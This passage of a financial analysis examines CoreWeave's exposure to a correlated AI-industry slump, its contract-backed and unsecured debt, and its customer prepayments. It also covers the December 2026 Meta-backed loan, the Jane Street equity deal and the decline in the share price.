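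A hypothetical supplier has two customers of equal size, each with a 10% chance of failing within five years, and can survive the loss of one but not both. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 10% × 10%, or 1%. With only one customer, the supplier's risk of ruin would be 10%, so adding the second cuts that risk by nine tenths.

Now suppose the failures have a common cause. There is a 10% chance of an AI slump, in which each customer has a 55% chance of failing. Without a slump, each has a 5% chance. Each customer's overall risk is still 10% (0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05), but the chance that both fail is now 3.25% (0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05²).

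The table adds a supplier with ten equal customers that would be ruined if five or more failed.

| How failures are related | At least one of two fails | Both of two fail | At least five of ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 19% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Linked by a possible slump | 16.75% | 3.25% | 7.4% |
| All fail together or not at all | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Ten customers make ruin very unlikely if they fail independently, but the risk is still 7.4% when a slump is possible. Adding hundreds more customers would not reduce it. On average, 55% of them would fail in a slump, so as customers were added, the chance of losing at least half would approach 10%, the chance of the slump itself. The supplier can reduce that risk only by finding customers that a slump would hurt less.

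These probabilities are invented, and nobody can observe the real ones. But the example shows why the Herfindahl-Hirschman index can be misleading here. The index would fall from 0.5 with two customers to 0.1 with ten, however closely the customers' fortunes were linked.

### Contracts, resale and other income

Even if CoreWeave's customers do face the same risk, its take-or-pay contracts give it some protection, because a customer whose own sales disappoint still owes the full fee. A slump would break the contracts only if it left customers unable to pay, rather than just wanting less capacity. The contracts therefore protect CoreWeave well against a mild slowdown, but less well against a severe one, in which AI labs could run out of money and ask to renegotiate.

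If CoreWeave lost a customer, it could also rent that customer's chips to someone else, which would have been easy during the shortage of mid-2026. But this works best when one customer fails for reasons specific to it. In a general slump, rental prices would fall just as CoreWeave needed new customers.

Customers with income that does not depend on selling AI offer CoreWeave better protection. Meta and Microsoft have their established businesses, and Jane Street has its trading profits. These three and the other financial firms probably account for between a third and two fifths of CoreWeave's backlog. Meta's two announced orders will cost it roughly $6 billion a year, about 4% of the $135 billion to $145 billion that Ehsan says it plans to invest in 2026, so it could cut its AI spending drastically and still pay CoreWeave.

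On this reasoning, the Anthropic deal made CoreWeave less dependent on a few customers but did little to reduce the risk those customers share. If Anthropic won business from OpenAI, CoreWeave would benefit from having both as customers. But a slump that hurt OpenAI would probably hurt Anthropic too.

The sell-off does not show how strong the shared-risk argument is. Investors were still eager to lend against Meta's contract in early December. That fits a fear that AI labs would fail together, but also a simpler fear that CoreWeave would run short of cash, since lenders with a claim on Meta's payments would be safer in either case. A new loan backed only by AI labs would be a better test, but CoreWeave does not appear to have sold one since the sell-off began.

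### How a customer's credit affects borrowing costs

Lenders whose loans are backed by a customer's contract are first in line for that customer's payments, so they can judge a loan largely by the customer's ability to pay and the value of the chips. If the loan earns an investment-grade rating, insurance companies that can buy only higher-quality debt may lend too, which lowers the rate further.

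Holders of CoreWeave's unsecured bonds get what is left after those lenders are paid. Their repayment depends on all of CoreWeave's customers and on its ability to finish data centers and refinance. Ehsan notes that on November 25, a 9% CoreWeave bond due in 2031 yielded 18% while banks were discussing a Meta-backed loan at 7% to 7.5%. Dina reported that when CoreWeave first described that loan on November 10, the loan's expected yield was about half that of the company's unsecured bonds.

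Lenders charge CoreWeave more when the income behind a loan is less certain. CoreWeave announced that its August 2026 loan carries a margin of 5.50 percentage points and ratings of Ba2 and BB+, just below investment grade. TheEnergyMag, citing Bloomberg, linked the loan to capacity for Anthropic, Jane Street and Hudson River Trading. If so, lenders are already charging much more to finance part of the Anthropic agreement than they charge for Meta's.

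Part of the difference comes from contract length. In the earlier contract-backed loans, the customer contracts lasted until the debt was due, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026). The August loan runs for about five years, but the contracts behind it average three years. CoreWeave will have to renew them or find new customers for the last two years, so the lenders carry some of the risk of a slump around 2029.

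If Anthropic's contract runs for the three-year average instead of five years, a total value of $2 billion to $13 billion would bring CoreWeave about $170 million to $1.1 billion a quarter. The top of that range would make Anthropic one of CoreWeave's largest customers. But the average may hide differences between the three buyers, and the modest size of the loan suggests a figure in the lower part of the range.

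A customer's credit also determines how much of the equipment lenders will pay for. The August loan covers at most 70% of capital spending, according to *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), while the new Meta loan covers more than 90%. CoreWeave has to raise the rest elsewhere. The table shows the overall cost if it did so at 18%, the late-November yield on its unsecured debt. The calculation uses a benchmark rate of 4%, roughly what the Meta loan's terms imply.

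| | Meta loan, December 2026 | August 2026 loan |
|---|---|---|
| Interest or yield on the loan | about 7.4% | about 9.5% |
| Share of equipment cost covered | 90% | 70% |
| Overall cost with the rest at 18% | about 8.5% | about 12% |

The overall gap is 3.6 points, or $36 million a year on $1 billion of equipment. Most of it comes from the larger share that CoreWeave has to raise on its own. As long as CoreWeave's credit is poor, customers like Meta are worth much more to it than lower-rated customers that bring in the same revenue.

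### The November results and the debt

CoreWeave's results on November 10 were strong on sales and weak on profit.

| $ million | September 2025 quarter | September 2026 quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,365 | 3,661 |
| Interest expense | 311 | 846 |
| Interest as a share of revenue | 23% | 23% |
| Net loss | 110 | 709 |

Operating income was $207 million, about a quarter of interest expense. But interest expense was the same share of revenue as a year earlier, and debt had not grown faster than revenue. CoreWeave owed about $21 billion at the end of 2025, or 3.4 times its annualized fourth-quarter revenue. At the end of September 2026 it owed about $46.9 billion, or 3.2 times on the same measure. The sell-off therefore had more to do with a change in what investors would accept than with a sudden worsening in these ratios.

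CoreWeave's interest bill will grow even if it borrows nothing more, because it took on much of the debt partway through the quarter. At the 7.9% average cost that Ehsan reports, interest on $46.9 billion is about $926 million a quarter.

Contract-backed loans made up about $17.6 billion of the total, or 38%, based on the balances Cape Fear Advisors lists. CoreWeave also owed $6.9 billion on loans from equipment suppliers and $4.2 billion on convertible notes sold during the quarter. Most of the remainder was older unsecured debt.

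The contract-backed loans also expose CoreWeave's parent company, which guarantees nearly all of them, apart from the March 2026 Meta loan and part of a 2025 loan. Under one loan, the repayment schedule stays the same even if CoreWeave and the customer agree to a smaller or cheaper contract, unless the lenders consent to a change. The parent would then have to cover the shortfall. If several customers failed in the same slump, several lenders could demand payment from the parent at the same time.

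CoreWeave must repay $10.97 billion of principal in 2027. At the end of June, the amount due that year was $6.18 billion. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that, at the September quarter's pace, 43% to 62% of the $10.97 billion, or $4.7 billion to $6.8 billion, falls outside the contract-backed loans. Refinancing that portion at 18% instead of 7.9% would cost an extra $480 million to $690 million a year.

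Nitin Agrawal said CoreWeave did not intend to sell more parent-level unsecured debt through 2027 "at current yields". The company could still do so if yields fall, and he projected up to $5 billion of new parent-level debt of some kind, according to Dina. The plan is a large change, because unsecured and convertible notes supplied $14.5 billion of the $25.9 billion net increase in debt during the first nine months of 2026.

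### The December financing

The planned Meta-backed loan had orders and a final price by early December but had not closed. *CoreWeave, Who Borrowed, and Who Pays* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that CoreWeave said on December 7 it was still "in the process of entering into" the agreement. The rating agency Fitch expected to rate the loan A−. The subsidiary will draw the full $4.35 billion at closing. Part will go to CoreWeave and the rest into an escrow account for later purchases. 金融界 described the debt as off CoreWeave's balance sheet, but Cape Fear Advisors conclude from the filings that the company will report it as its own.

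CoreWeave announced $3 billion of new equity the same day. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *CoreWeave says it has funded its AI cloud contracts through 2027* that Jane Street would pay $60 for each share, 25% above the last closing price. But each $60 also buys a warrant, a right to buy another share at $95 until December 2031. Cape Fear Advisors value the warrant at $18 to $32, so Jane Street is in effect paying $28 to $42 for the share, less than the market price.

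CoreWeave said it could deliver its existing backlog through 2027 with these sums, together with $650 million from other share sales and a customer prepayment of more than $1.5 billion. New contracts would need more money. Analysts expected the company to spend about $46 billion in 2027 and to use more than $27 billion of cash, according to 金融界.

### Whether prepayments replace one dependence with another

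CoreWeave expected to collect about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits in the three months after its November results. Customer prepayments had added $3.5 billion to its cash in the first nine months of 2026. According to Cape Fear Advisors, customers had paid in advance on 70% of the year's deals, in some cases for the entire contract.

Prepayments reduce CoreWeave's need for loans. Borrowing $9 billion at its average rate would cost $711 million a year in interest. Prepayments also limit CoreWeave's losses if a customer fails, so a large upfront payment from an AI lab with uncertain finances may be worth more than a longer contract.

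But CoreWeave gets this money only once. Suppose a customer signs a five-year contract at $1 billion a year and pays for the last year in advance. In the fifth year CoreWeave records $1 billion of revenue but receives no cash from that customer, and it still has to pay for power, staff and rent. If it has spent the prepayment on chips, as it plans to, it will need cash from other customers or new loans to cover those bills.

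Prepayments can also reduce how much CoreWeave can borrow. Cape Fear Advisors explains that, where the loan terms are public, lenders subtract what the customer has already paid from the contract's value. So a $1 billion prepayment adds less than $1 billion of funding if it reduces the size of a loan backed by the contract.

CoreWeave may also have to return customers' prepayments, because some contracts let the customer cancel and get its money back, for instance after a long delay. If a data center is late, CoreWeave could lose the expected revenue and also have to refund cash it has already spent. A lender with a fixed repayment schedule might be easier to deal with than a customer entitled to an immediate refund.

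Prepayments therefore make CoreWeave less dependent on lenders but more dependent on customers, though not to the same degree. Global Data Center Hub noted that customers' advances of $2.1 billion in the September quarter exceeded the cash CoreWeave generated from its operations. Without them, its operations would have used up cash. If CoreWeave keeps growing this way, it will need customers to pay early for new contracts as well as on time for old ones, and an AI slump could stop the early payments long before anyone defaulted.

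Jane Street is now both a customer of CoreWeave and an investor in it. It bought $1 billion of shares in April and agreed to buy $3 billion of shares and warrants in December, a total equal to two thirds of its $6 billion cloud order. These investments give it a strong reason to want CoreWeave to survive, but CoreWeave also relies on it for revenue and capital.

### The share price in early December

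CoreWeave's shares closed at $102.00 on April 10, the day of the Anthropic announcement. By early December they had lost about half that value.

| Date in 2026 | Share price ($) | Change from April 10 |
|---|---|---|
| November 25, low during the day | 37.40 | −63% |
| November 25, close | 42.57 | −58% |
| December 3, close | 54.62 | −46% |
| December 4, close | 47.94 | −53% |
| December 7, early trading | 45.31 | −56% |

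The shares gained 28% in the five trading days to December 3, helped by demand for the Meta-backed loan, then lost more than half of that gain the next day. The last price in the table, from the German report *AKTIE IM FOKUS* (2026), followed the announcement of the share sale to Jane Street.

From April 10 to December 4, the shares that existed in April lost about $28.8 billion in value, more than five times the $5.3 billion they gained on the day of the Anthropic deal. According to 金融界, CoreWeave's notes due in 2032 recovered slightly, from 71.75 cents on the dollar in late November to 79.25 cents on December 3. Default insurance became cheaper that week but still cost more than twice as much as in June.
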